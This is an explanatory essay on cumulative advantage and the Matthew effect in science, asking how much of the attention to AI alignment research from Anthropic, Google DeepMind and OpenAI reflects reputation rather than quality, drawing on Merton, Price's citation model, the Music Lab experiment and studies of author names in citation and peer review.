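# Cumulative advantage and the Matthew effect in attention to alignment research

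## What are priority, recognition and the Matthew effect, and where do they appear in alignment research?

Cumulative advantage is any process in which having an advantage now raises the chance of gaining more of it later. The Matthew effect is a special case in science, where well-known researchers get more credit than unknown ones for work of equal quality. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of it happens inside a few "labs", the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nearly everyone in the field knows those names, so the labs' research may get some of its attention because of who published it.

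### How science pays its researchers

People who make something valuable usually keep it or sell it, but scientists publish their results, which anyone can then use for free. In a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discoveries*, Merton proposed that scientists receive recognition in return, meaning credit from other scientists competent to judge the work. Income, promotion and better equipment matter too, but in this account they follow from recognition. This would explain why scientists have quarrelled over priority, which is acknowledgement as the first to make a discovery. A scientist who reaches the same result second gets little for the same work. Merton also thought that the emphasis on being first could tempt scientists to fake evidence, or to hoard their own data while freely using everyone else's.

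Three decades later, Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) recast the argument in terms of property. Scientists gain ownership of a finding only by giving it away, because publication attaches their name to it, and what they own is a right to acknowledgement. This arrangement dates to the seventeenth century, when Henry Oldenburg, editor of the Royal Society's *Transactions*, persuaded secretive investigators to disclose their results in return for guaranteed credit. The amount of credit varies widely. A few people, such as Newton and Darwin, give their names to an era. The Nobel Prize ranks well below that, followed by medals, named chairs and election to learned societies. The smallest and most common unit is the citation, which Merton called a "pellet of peer recognition".

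A citation tells readers where to find a source and gives its author recognition. Merton noted that the author receives this recognition whether the citing paper accepts or rejects the claim. A high citation count therefore shows that many people have used or discussed a paper, but not that they believe it.

### The Matthew effect

The first evidence for the effect came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who interviewed American Nobel laureates in the early 1960s for her doctoral dissertation at Columbia University. One physicist told her, "The world is peculiar in this matter of how it gives credit." The laureates repeatedly complained that eminent scientists got too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work.

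In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton drew on those interviews and found the pattern mainly in two situations. One is when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together. Readers remember the famous name and tend to assume the idea was the famous author's. Some laureates tried to correct for this by putting their names last or leaving them off, but it did not help much. Readers still credited the laureates who were listed last, and a student's paper without the laureate's name risked going unread. Junior authors could recover the lost credit only if they went on to do strong work of their own, which led colleagues to revise their view of the earlier papers.

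The other situation is multiple discovery, where two or more people independently make the same finding at about the same time. The better-known discoverer usually gets the main credit. Early in their career, one physicist was irritated to see famous people get credit for things the physicist had also worked out. Later, as a laureate, the physicist suspected they were getting credit from colleagues for ideas that others had reached first.

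Merton explains in the 1988 paper why he chose these two situations. Showing that credit is skewed requires comparing contributions that are the same or nearly so, because otherwise a gap in credit could be a gap in merit. Co-authors share a single paper, and independent discoverers have roughly the same result, so in both cases the contributions are about equal in quality but carry different names.

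Even a case that appears to meet the condition can fail to do so. The biologists Richard Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two papers from a fully shared project back to back in one journal, swapping the order of their names. Merton reports that the paper with Hubby's name first received about 310 citations and the one with Lewontin's first about 525. Lewontin was better known among their audience of population geneticists, and the pair considered the gap a clear Matthew effect. But the less-cited paper described a laboratory method and the other applied it to natural populations, so population geneticists might have cited the application more often whoever had written it.

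Merton argued that the laureates' testimony was credible because it went against their own interest. This is a reason to believe the effect exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Laureates who feel they get too much credit cannot say how much of it is excess, and interviews with them leave out scientists who never won. In a note to the 1968 paper, Merton conceded that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet checked whether higher-ranking scientists get more citations when scientists of unequal rank make the same discovery, and he proposed checking this.

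The 1968 paper has its own problem of credit. It appeared under Merton's name alone, but in 1973 he wrote that it drew so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews and other material that it should have carried both names. He repeated this in 1988. By then he was one of the most famous sociologists alive, and the paper is still generally known as his.

### Who gets read, and who gets a seat

Merton's 1968 paper also claims that reputation influences what people read. In a field with thousands of new papers a year, this may matter more than his claim about fairness. Studies from the period suggested that any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and that psychologists chose between 15 and 23 percent of their articles because of who wrote them. People who can't read everything need some way to choose, and it is quick to check for a familiar name.

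Merton thought the process was self-confirming. Readers expect a paper by an eminent scientist to be important, so they read it carefully and get more out of it. The expectation can be reasonable, since eminent scientists often became eminent by writing good papers. Merton thought the habit could also help science by getting important results noticed sooner. It becomes a problem when readers rely on the author's name instead of reading the paper. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once rejected a manuscript that was missing Lord Rayleigh's name, taking the author for a crank, and found merits in it after learning who had written it.

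Merton cited a survey by the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole, who had asked more than 1,300 American physicists whether they knew the work of 120 colleagues. On average, 85 percent knew the work of the Nobel laureates on the list, compared with 72 percent for other members of the National Academy of Sciences, 38 percent for people with lesser awards, and 17 percent for people with none. These figures fit the theory, but they would look much the same if prizes simply went to those who had done the best work. Merton called the evidence tangential for a different reason, which was that the figures measure how well physicists knew a colleague's whole output, while his claim was about single papers.

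Limited places at the top add to the inequality. The French Academy has 40 seats, so in every generation it leaves out people as able as its members. Merton borrowed the phrase "the forty-first chair" for those left out, who in the Academy's case include Descartes, Pascal, Molière and Proust. He applied it to the Nobel Prize too, where they include Mendeleev and the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. Misjudgement explains some of these omissions, but the shortage of places explains more. If there are ten places and fifteen people of equal merit, five miss out even when the judges make no mistakes, and from then on others treat the ten and the five very differently.

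Massimiano Bucchi, in *The Joys and Sorrows of the Matthew Effect*, describes how fast that treatment can change. In 1996 a committee of British experts refused the chemist Harold Kroto a grant. Two hours later the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced that Kroto would share the Nobel Prize, and the committee reversed its decision, though the application had not changed. A defender of the committee could argue that the prize was new information, since the Swedish judges had presumably examined Kroto's work closely. This is a common defense of relying on reputation, and it is often partly right, because a name is some evidence of quality. But it doesn't show that the name deserves as much weight as people give it.

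### Cumulative advantage, the Matthew effect and resource advantage

Recognition also brings scientists larger facilities and better students, so their next project starts from a stronger position. In 1968 Merton treated this as an institutional version of the Matthew effect. By 1988 he was using "cumulative advantage" as the wider term for the way opportunities and rewards pile up for individuals and organisations until something checks the process. Many writers still conflate the two terms. FORRT's *Matthew effect (in science)*, a current glossary entry, covers credit and funding in one definition and describes the result as cumulative advantage.

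Priority, recognition and the Matthew effect are worth keeping apart. Suppose a researcher at a lab and a researcher at a small nonprofit publish the same method for detecting when a language model is lying. The papers come out in the same month and the experiments are equally good. The Matthew effect occurs if readers cite the lab researcher's paper five times as often because they recognise the name.

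Now suppose instead that the lab researcher had far more computing power and access to a model that outsiders could not examine. The lab paper is more informative because it tests the method on larger systems. If it gets more citations for that reason, the cause is a resource advantage, meaning better or more work made possible by money, staff, computing power or access to models. In both versions, the lab researcher ends the year with a stronger record, which brings invitations and collaborators that help with the next paper. This process is called cumulative advantage, and it occurs whatever the source of the original lead.

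Anyone who attributes the labs' lead to a Matthew effect is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the labs' work was no better than others'. Resource advantage raises a different problem, because the better paper deserves its extra readers, but the same person could not have written it while working for a different employer.

Researchers can seldom separate these causes in real data. Zuckerman found that 49 percent of the future American laureates who worked in universities did their prize-winning research at five of them, which together employed under 3 percent of American faculty. Famous departments may have drawn extra notice to their members' work, and they certainly had better equipment. They were also good at spotting and keeping talented people. Each of these would produce such a concentration.

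An early lead does not grow forever. Merton asked why Harvard, Columbia and the Rockefeller, despite their advantages, had not won nearly every American Nobel Prize, and he offered some guesses. Talented junior scientists may not want to work in their teachers' shadow. A poorer university can put its money into one department and make it first-rate, and governments sometimes spread funds deliberately. He acknowledged that nobody had systematically studied these counteracting forces in science.

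### Who does alignment research

The labs are one part of the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers on AI safety, which covers governance and forecasting as well as alignment. Its sources include Anthropic, Google Research and Meta; university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI; nonprofits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. It also added some authors individually. Independent researchers, who often live on short grants, also publish in the field.

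The number of AI safety papers has grown very quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which also defines AI safety broadly, found 34 safety papers at the conferences it covered in 2020, or 0.5 percent of accepted papers. For 2025 it found 1,282, or 6.4 percent. If Merton was right that readers rely more on reputation as the literature grows, reputation should matter a good deal in this field. This prediction comes from older sciences, and the growth figures alone cannot confirm it.

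Most of this work is now prosaic alignment, which is alignment research on systems built with today's machine-learning methods. According to AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, the approach assumes that scaling up current techniques could produce artificial general intelligence without new ideas about the nature of intelligence. Researchers can then test proposals on existing systems. In preference learning, for example, a system infers what people want from the choices they make. The older alternative is theory meant to hold for any intelligent agent, regardless of its design.

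Prosaic work came to dominate alignment research after 2022, once capable language models were in wide use and researchers had something to experiment on, but the shift towards it began well before then. *What just happened?* dates a partial shift towards practical, empirical research to around the founding of OpenAI in 2015, and names the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an early step. The entries in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly map of the field from the group Arb Research, add up to about 200 outputs on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models), about 180 on evaluations (tests of how models behave) and about 65 under the theory headings. These totals probably understate theory, since the review, by its own account, mostly captures problems on which people can already write a paper.

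In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth disputes that the better approach won. He compares the field to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is, and argues that researchers flocked to problems that were easy to study and left the hard ones alone. Whether or not he is right, the shift changed who could do well. A theorist can work almost anywhere, but experiments on the most capable models need computing power and access, and the labs control much of both. Some of the labs' lead may therefore come from the change in what the field studies rather than from their reputations.

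### What counts as recognition in alignment

Alignment has no Nobel Prize, and much of its research never appears in a journal. To map the field, the *Shallow review* went through every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv, all posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. Researchers gain recognition in much the same places. They receive citations to their preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. On LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, three linked discussion sites, readers vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma for both posts and users.

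Fellowships and jobs are larger forms of recognition. A fellowship typically gives a newcomer a few months' funding and an experienced mentor. A job at a lab brings pay, standing, and the models and computing power that make the next paper better, so one hiring decision can turn recognition into a resource advantage. Both have limited places, so some people who are just as good as those chosen will occupy the "forty-first chair" and miss out.

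Merton's scheme fits the labs imperfectly. In his account, other rewards come from the esteem of fellow scientists, but a company also pays for work that helps its products. A company can also keep a finding secret, and citations and karma can only reward what it chooses to release. Merton warned in his 1988 paper that a return to secrecy in commercially minded science would change how science works.

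*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for the safety and reliability research they released than the leading academic institutions it compared them with. The labs may have published better papers, because of abler staff or greater resources. Readers may also have given them extra credit for their names. These explanations can both be true, and they become hard to separate over time, because a reputation that a lab earned with one good paper keeps attracting readers to its later papers, whatever their quality.

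## How does a small early lead in attention grow into a large one?

Researchers often find papers through the reference lists of other papers. A paper with fifty citations appears in fifty of those lists, so new readers come across it more often than a paper with two, and some of them will cite it. Its lead can keep growing even if nobody thinks it is the better paper.

### Price's rule

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned this idea into a mathematical rule in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). Under the rule, a paper gains citations at a rate proportional to its existing citation count plus a constant. Without the constant, a paper with no citations would never get any. Price set it at one, which amounts to counting publication as a paper's first citation. A paper with nine citations is then ten times as likely to get the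 next one as a paper with none.

If new papers keep arriving and all follow this rule, the citation counts settle into a heavy-tailed distribution, where most papers have very few citations and a few have very many. At the top end, the distribution is a power law, meaning that the number of papers with *n* citations is inversely proportional to *n* raised to the power 2 + 1/*c*, where *c* is the average number of citations per paper. With an average of one citation, the power is 3, so papers with 200 citations are about an eighth as common as papers with 100.

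For this case, the share of papers with exactly *n* citations is 4/((*n*+1)(*n*+2)(*n*+3)). Two-thirds of papers have no citations, one in 66 has ten or more, and about one in 5,000 has a hundred or more. The calculation treats all papers as equally good, so they differ only in age and luck, and age has a large effect. If each new paper cites one earlier paper, then by the time a field has 10,000 papers, the hundredth will have about nine citations on average, and the 5,000th will have less than half of one.

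Price compared the rule with the Science Citation Index, which records which papers cite which. For citations made in a single year, the rule predicted a power of about 3, and a computer count of nearly 1.9 million papers from the 1967 index gave 3.2. About 73 percent of the papers cited that year were cited just once, and about 28 in every 10,000 were cited more than 20 times. The rule did reasonably well over other periods too. For five years of citations it predicted a power near 2 and Price found 2.1, and for three months it predicted about 6 and he found 5.3, though he counted only about 6,000 papers by hand for each period.

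Price's model did worse with the most-cited paper, a 1951 article by Oliver Lowry and colleagues on measuring protein. That paper had 29,655 citations between 1961 and 1972, and the runner-up had 6,281. Price treated the Lowry paper as an anomaly.

The good fit elsewhere means that Price's rule could have produced the citation counts, but a process in which papers differ in quality can produce the same distribution. The fact that a few alignment papers have thousands of citations and many have almost none is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the most-cited papers are the best ones or that the distribution is unfair.

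### Two equally good papers

Price derived the distribution from a modified version of Pólya's urn, a model from probability theory. In the standard version, an urn holds balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time.

Suppose the two colours are two equally good papers on the same question, and each ball is a citation. Both papers start with one. The next citation is equally likely to go to either, but the paper that gets it then leads two to one and has a two-thirds chance of getting the following citation. After two new citations, the split is equally likely to be 3–1, 2–2 or 1–3. When the papers have 100 citations between them, every split from 99–1 to 1–99 is still equally likely.

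In the long run, either paper's share of the citations is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so there is an even chance that one of the two equally good papers ends up with at least 75 percent. If readers had chosen by tossing a coin, each paper would almost always have between 35 and 65 of the first hundred citations.

In the urn model, if one paper starts with three citations and the other with one, the leader has a 0.875 probability of keeping its majority in the long run. (The chance that its share ends up below half is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight.) The leader's share stays at 75 percent on average, so by the time the papers have 100 citations between them, the expected split is 75 to 25, and the expected lead has grown from two citations to fifty.

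Early citations matter most because each one changes the proportions more. The first new citation in the evenly matched urn raises the leader's share from 50 to 67 percent. When the papers have 50 citations each, the next one raises it by only half a percentage point. An old lead is therefore hard to overturn. At 30 citations to 10, the ratio is still three to one, but the trailing paper has only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of ending up with the majority.

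In Pólya's urn, a citation to one paper lowers the other's chances. Price changed this so that being cited raised a paper's chances and going uncited had no effect, because he did not consider going uncited an event. In the verse from Matthew that Merton quoted, the poor also lose what they have, but Price found that he could explain the citation data without this loss.

### Where the early lead comes from

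Price realized that the rule could not explain how a successful paper gets started. He estimated that each existing citation produced only about 0.07 new ones a year, so a paper needed about 14 citations to expect one more each year. He argued that this was too slow to explain how a paper like Lowry's became so heavily cited. He concluded that most papers receive a "first pulse" of citations soon after publication, while other researchers are judging the work, and that the size of this pulse usually determines how the paper does afterwards.

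Price took a paper's first citations as a measure of its quality. For studying the Matthew effect, this is the weakest step in his argument, because his data didn't show why researchers cited a paper in its first months. They may have judged it good, or they may have read it because they knew the author's name, and Price's rule multiplies the lead in either case.

Price also suggested that the process affects careers as well as papers. Authors who published only once had about a one-in-four chance of being cited, while nearly all of the core authors who kept publishing were cited every year. He thought a good reception encouraged authors to write again and helped them win promotion and tenure. Differences in ability would produce the same correlation, so the figures do not show how much the encouragement mattered.

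### Adding quality to the model

The physicists Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási built quality into this kind of model by giving each item a fixed number called its fitness. A paper's rate of gaining citations is its fitness multiplied by the citations it already has. If two papers have the same number of citations, one with fitness 2 gains new ones twice as fast as one with fitness 1. In 2013 Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Barabási applied the idea to the citation histories of individual papers and added a term for ageing, because papers lose readers over time.

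Under the basic fitness rule, the better paper eventually overtakes the weaker one, even if it starts behind. How long this takes depends on how much better it is. Suppose again that the weaker paper leads by three citations to one, ignoring chance and ageing. If the better paper has twice the fitness, it catches up when both have 9 citations. If its fitness is 50 percent higher, it catches up at 27, and if 10 percent higher, at 177,147. No alignment paper is likely to get that many citations, so in practice a slightly better paper stays behind.

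It is also hard to infer from citation counts why a paper was cited. When the two papers in the first example have nine citations each, one got there through a head start and the other through quality, and both counts have been rising faster and faster. A long enough record would separate them, since the better paper has the higher growth rate, but the early counts are so small that a few chance citations can hide the difference.

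Researchers infer a paper's fitness from how quickly it attracts citations, which many things besides merit can affect. Even a perfect estimate of fitness would therefore not show whether the paper deserved its citations. If readers are twice as willing to cite a paper because it comes from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, it has twice the fitness. The Matthew effect can thus appear in these models as an early lead, higher fitness, or both.

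Some papers go unread for decades and then suddenly attract attention, which neither luck nor fitness explains. In a 2025 preprint, Sadamori Kojaku and colleagues proposed a third factor, the changing interests of research communities. The blog post *Why do some papers keep getting cited, and most don't?* (2026) summarises their model. Papers close to a community's current interests get cited, so an old paper can revive when a community moves towards its subject. A paper can also lose readers when the community moves away, even if its quality and its author's reputation stay the same. This might apply to some of the older theoretical work on alignment, which lost attention when most researchers turned to language models, though Kojaku and colleagues tested their model on science, law and patents in general.

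### Rerunning history with songs

Nobody can restart a research field to see whether the same papers would become famous again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran this kind of test for pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website, often called the Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website for American teenagers.

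The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two conditions. People in the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random among eight "worlds" with separate download counts, all starting from zero. About 700 people entered each world, and about 1,400 entered the independent condition. The researchers ran the experiment twice with different participants. The first time, the songs appeared in random order on a grid, and the second time, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

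Salganik and colleagues tried to choose music that participants did not already know. They screened out bands that toured widely, and showed the list to a college radio DJ and a music editor, neither of whom recognised anything on it. They also asked participants about a few bands that were not in the experiment. About 14 percent said they had heard of Peter on Fire, a band the researchers had made up.

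People were more likely to listen to songs with higher popularity counts. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that participants in the first experiment had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the most popular song at the time, and about a 7 percent chance of listening to a song of average popularity. When the page listed songs by popularity, the chances were almost 50 percent and about 5 percent.

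The result was more inequality, which the researchers measured with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when all songs have equal downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent condition. The worlds' coefficients ran from 0.28 to 0.42 in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, where the independent condition had 0.19. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the two experiments to the gap in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

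Success also became harder to predict. The same song, with the same starting count and the same kind of audience, could do well in one world and badly in another. On average, a song's market share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The average difference between worlds was about 50 percent larger in the second experiment than in the first, although this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

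Quality limited this effect. Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its popularity in the independent condition, where nobody could copy anyone else. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. This is roughly what the fitness model predicts, with large differences in quality surviving a bad start and small ones disappearing.

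The definition makes quality relative to an audience. Salganik and Watts ran a third experiment with 2,930 people who were older and more international. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment. In the third, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Success was also more predictable with this audience. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because participants listened to about seven songs each instead of three or four, so they were less likely to miss good songs. If the same holds for research, a field whose members read widely should depend less on early luck than one whose members read only what is already popular.

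### Does quality catch up?

The Music Lab worlds stopped after about 700 people each, and van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that they were on their way to correcting themselves. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely the ranking of songs matched their quality. In the first experiment, the correlation rose in all eight worlds, from 0.57–0.69 to 0.73–0.81. It would have been about 0.79 if people had chosen independently. In the second experiment, the correlation rose in seven of the eight worlds and fell in one.

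In a tougher test, the researchers swapped the download counts partway through in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa. The best song still recovered, and later participants downloaded it more than the worst song, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

Van de Rijt argues that an inferior option keeps its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15 percent of people would choose an option on their own, but by chance 95 percent of the early choosers picked it. If the next people give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, 55 percent of them will choose it. That is still a majority, but it lowers the option's overall share, so the people after them see a smaller majority and are less likely to choose it.

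In Pólya's urn, the probability of the next choice equals the share of past choices, so it sits on the boundary. If readers also give quality any weight, the better paper's share will grow, though perhaps as slowly as in the fitness example. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices between pairs of options, such as songs, pictures and election candidates. The option that people preferred when choosing alone ended up ahead in every trial.

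This is good evidence that popularity alone seldom keeps a clearly worse option on top. But van de Rijt limits the argument to cases where people can see the unpopular options and have some sense of how good they are. Music Lab participants saw all 48 songs on one page and could judge a song in a few minutes. Researchers may need hours to judge one paper and never see most of the thousands available, so they cannot correct the neglect of those they miss.

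### What happens when a field grows

Fields differ greatly in how much there is to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects, covering 1960 to 2014. One might expect a flood of new papers to push out the old favourites. They found the reverse. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already at the top. Electrical and electronic engineering is their main example:

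| Papers published per year | Citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations going to the top 1% | Citations going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also became harder to displace. Chu and Evans compared each field's list of its 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 in fields publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields publishing 100,000. In the largest fields, the top papers received about the same number of citations every year. Annual citations fell by about 17 percent a year for papers just outside the top 1 percent, and by about a quarter for those further down.

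One proposed explanation is that overloaded readers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, which encourages authors to cite those papers and avoid ideas that are hard to relate to them. Another is that new ideas compete for attention, so when many arrive at once, none holds it long enough to spread through the whole field.

This changes how Price's rule works for newcomers. Among papers published in 1980 in fields with 1,000 papers a year, those that reached the top 0.1 percent took a median of nine years to get there, which fits a slow build-up of citations. In fields with 100,000 papers a year, very few papers reached the top 0.1 percent, and those that did took a median of less than one year. In a crowded field, a good paper by an unknown author may not get the years it would need to build an audience.

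Large fields also tend to be old, and an old field might have a settled canon for good reasons. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans tried to separate size from age. After adjusting for the calendar year and for lasting differences between fields, they found that a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by about 0.09, roughly as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would then add only about 0.18, so size still seems to matter, but less than the raw difference of 0.49 suggests. Individual authors also cited the top papers more as their field grew, so the change did not come only from new researchers with different habits.

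A field can advance even when its list of most-cited papers stays stable. The same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology since 1982, yet Chu and Evans acknowledge that few people would call the field stagnant. Like Lowry's paper, it describes a way to measure protein, and biologists keep citing a method as long as they use it.

Under the broad definition in *Whose Safety?*, AI safety had 1,282 conference papers in 2025. Even after its rapid growth, it is a small field by the standards of Chu and Evans. In fields of that size, lists of top papers change a good deal and unknown papers have time to rise. But alignment researchers also have to follow the wider literature on artificial intelligence, which was already among the ten largest subjects in the data.

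If alignment follows the same path, papers that became well known before the boom should become harder to displace, and a new paper's chances of becoming well known should increasingly depend on how many people read it in its first weeks. That would favour authors readers already recognise, including those at the labs, although Chu and Evans did not examine who wrote the papers that rose quickly.

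## How large is the Matthew effect where it has been measured?

An author's name can give a paper an early lead, and under a rule like Price's that lead grows. The size of the lead is hard to measure because, as Merton pointed out, papers may differ in credit because they differ in merit, and nobody can observe a paper's quality directly. The usual substitutes for quality are citation counts and the journal's standing, but the author's reputation may have influenced both.

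Many researchers have tried to adjust for quality statistically. In *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, Simcoe and Waguespack (2009) argue that this adjustment is least reliable when the quality of the work is hard to judge. That is when readers should rely most on names, but an outside researcher will find the quality even harder to judge than they do. More convincing studies keep the work fixed while something else changes, such as the author's standing or the name readers see.

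### Papers written before the prize

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation, appoints leading biomedical scientists as investigators and gives them large research budgets. The money may improve their later papers, so Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (*Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, 2012) looked at whether papers published before the appointment, which the money could not improve, gained citations faster after it.

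They compared 424 investigators whom the institute appointed between 1984 and 2003 with 2,375 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They tried to match each paper an investigator had published before the appointment with a comparison scientist's paper from the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and a nearly identical citation record up to the year before the appointment. They found matches for 3,636 of the 7,469 papers.

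The overall effect was small. Ten years after the appointment, the investigators' papers averaged about 61 citations and their partners about 56, up from 21 and 20. Most of the gain went to papers published in the year before the appointment. Over ten years, these received about 24 more citations than their partners, which averaged 68. That gain of about 35 percent would lift a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The boost was about three citations in the first year and then slowly shrank. Papers that were at least two years old at the time of the appointment gained little or nothing.

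Azoulay and colleagues also showed how a looser comparison can mislead. They compared papers written after the appointment, matching the scientists on past success but not the papers on quality. The investigators' papers had about ten more citations each. Also requiring both papers to come from the same journal reduced the gap by more than a third.

For the papers from the year before the appointment, the size of the boost depended on how uncertain their quality was:

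- In less prestigious journals, papers gained about 2.6 citations a year, compared with 1.3 in more prestigious ones.
- Papers on newer topics gained about 2.3 a year, and those on older topics about 0.8.
- Papers that drew heavily on other fields gained about 3.5 a year, and those that stayed closer to their own field about 0.9.

The gains of 0.8 and 0.9 were too small to distinguish from zero. Investigators with fewer citations before the appointment gained about 2.9 citations per paper per year, while those who already had many gained only about 0.3, perhaps because readers learn little from an honour given to someone whose work they already know.

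The result for recent papers is weaker because a paper published a few months before the appointment has a very short citation record, so two papers can look alike even if one is better. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the extra citations came from the scientific elite, the group that supplies the selection committee, and found that most did not. This makes it unlikely that the judges were simply citing their own choices. The judges may still have recognised good papers before those papers had gathered many citations, in which case some of the boost reflects quality.

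The study may also understate the effect of a scientist's reputation. The comparison scientists were prizewinners themselves, so the appointment only moved people from high standing to higher standing. The study doesn't show what would happen to an unknown scientist who suddenly became famous.

Doleac, Hengel and Mohnen (2025), in *The golden leap*, applied a similar idea to economics, where researchers give great weight to publishing in one of five journals. They tracked citations to the earlier papers of 3,897 economists before and after each economist's first article in one of these journals. After that article, each earlier paper gained on average one to three extra citations a year, assuming that citations would otherwise have continued on their earlier course. These papers had somewhat under 60 citations each, so a few years of such gains would make a noticeable difference.

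The gain was much larger for women than for their male co-authors on the same top-five article. Doleac and colleagues' explanation is that readers had known less about the women's earlier work. They tested this on cases where readers had probably already come across the earlier papers, for instance because the top-five article had first circulated in a widely read working paper series. Citations still rose in these cases, but by about the same amount for men and women.

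Some of the extra citations therefore seem to have come from people discovering work they had missed, and some from people who already knew the work and now had more reason to cite it. Such discoveries can correct earlier neglect, so the attention that follows fame is sometimes deserved.

### Names hidden behind "et al."

Simcoe and Waguespack found a case in which announcements of new work sometimes left out authors' names. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a voluntary organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and staff used to announce each one in an email listing its authors. From 1999, as submissions surged, staff sometimes replaced some authors' names in the email with "et al.", although the front page of the draft still listed them all.

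Simcoe and Waguespack studied 3,719 drafts submitted on their authors' own initiative between 2000 and 2003. They counted an author as high-status if that person had ever chaired one of the organisation's working groups, a role similar to a journal editor's. A draft had a 5.5 percent chance of publication when no author was a chair and the email listed everyone. The chance was 10 percentage points higher when the email named a chair.

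Hiding the chair's name removed 6.6 of those 10 points. This figure adjusts for staff using "et al." most at busy times, when other drafts also did worse. So about two-thirds of the advantage of having a chair as an author came from the name in the email. The estimate in the published version of the paper, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, is up to three-quarters. Only 127 drafts had a chair's name hidden, so neither figure is precise.

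Hiding a name had such a large effect, even though readers could find it by opening the draft, probably because many people never opened most drafts. The organisation received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each. Drafts whose emails named a chair came up on more of the organisation's mailing lists. Simcoe and Waguespack think the name attracted attention early on, which brought comments that helped the authors improve the draft. If so, a name can lead to a better final document even when the first version was no better than its rivals.

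Hiding a chair's name made no detectable difference for another 1,326 drafts, which belonged to the working groups' own agendas. People were likely to read these whoever had written them, and about 47 percent reached publication, compared with 7 percent of the individual submissions.

Simcoe and Waguespack also asked whether chairs' names were helping weak drafts get published. If so, chairs' published documents should have been cited less than other people's. Citations from patents showed no clear difference, and those from academic journals were inconclusive. They tentatively concluded that names were a reasonable guide to quality, but an unknown author with an equally good draft would still have been at a disadvantage.

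### What reviewers do with a name

An author's name can affect peer reviewers' verdicts even after they have agreed to read a paper. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017), Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin compared single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are, with double-blind review, in which they do not, at a conference on web search and data mining. Each of 500 papers had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not, except for a few papers that received only three reviews.

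The researchers used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of quality. For papers of equal measured quality, reviewers who saw the names had 2.10 times the odds of giving a favourable score if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. The odds were 1.63 times as high for a famous author and 1.58 times as high for a top university. Multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise a 25 percent chance of a favourable score to about 41 percent. The estimate for companies is uncertain, with a plausible range from about 1.3 to 3.4.

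This is the only one of these experiments that estimates the effect separately for well-known technology companies, so it bears most directly on the AI labs. But Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods. One problem is that the blinded scores were a rough measure of quality, because two blinded reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (their scores had a correlation of only 0.38). If company papers were better than those scores suggested, reviewers who saw the names might have rated them higher for that reason. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who saw names favoured papers from top universities and companies at that stage too.

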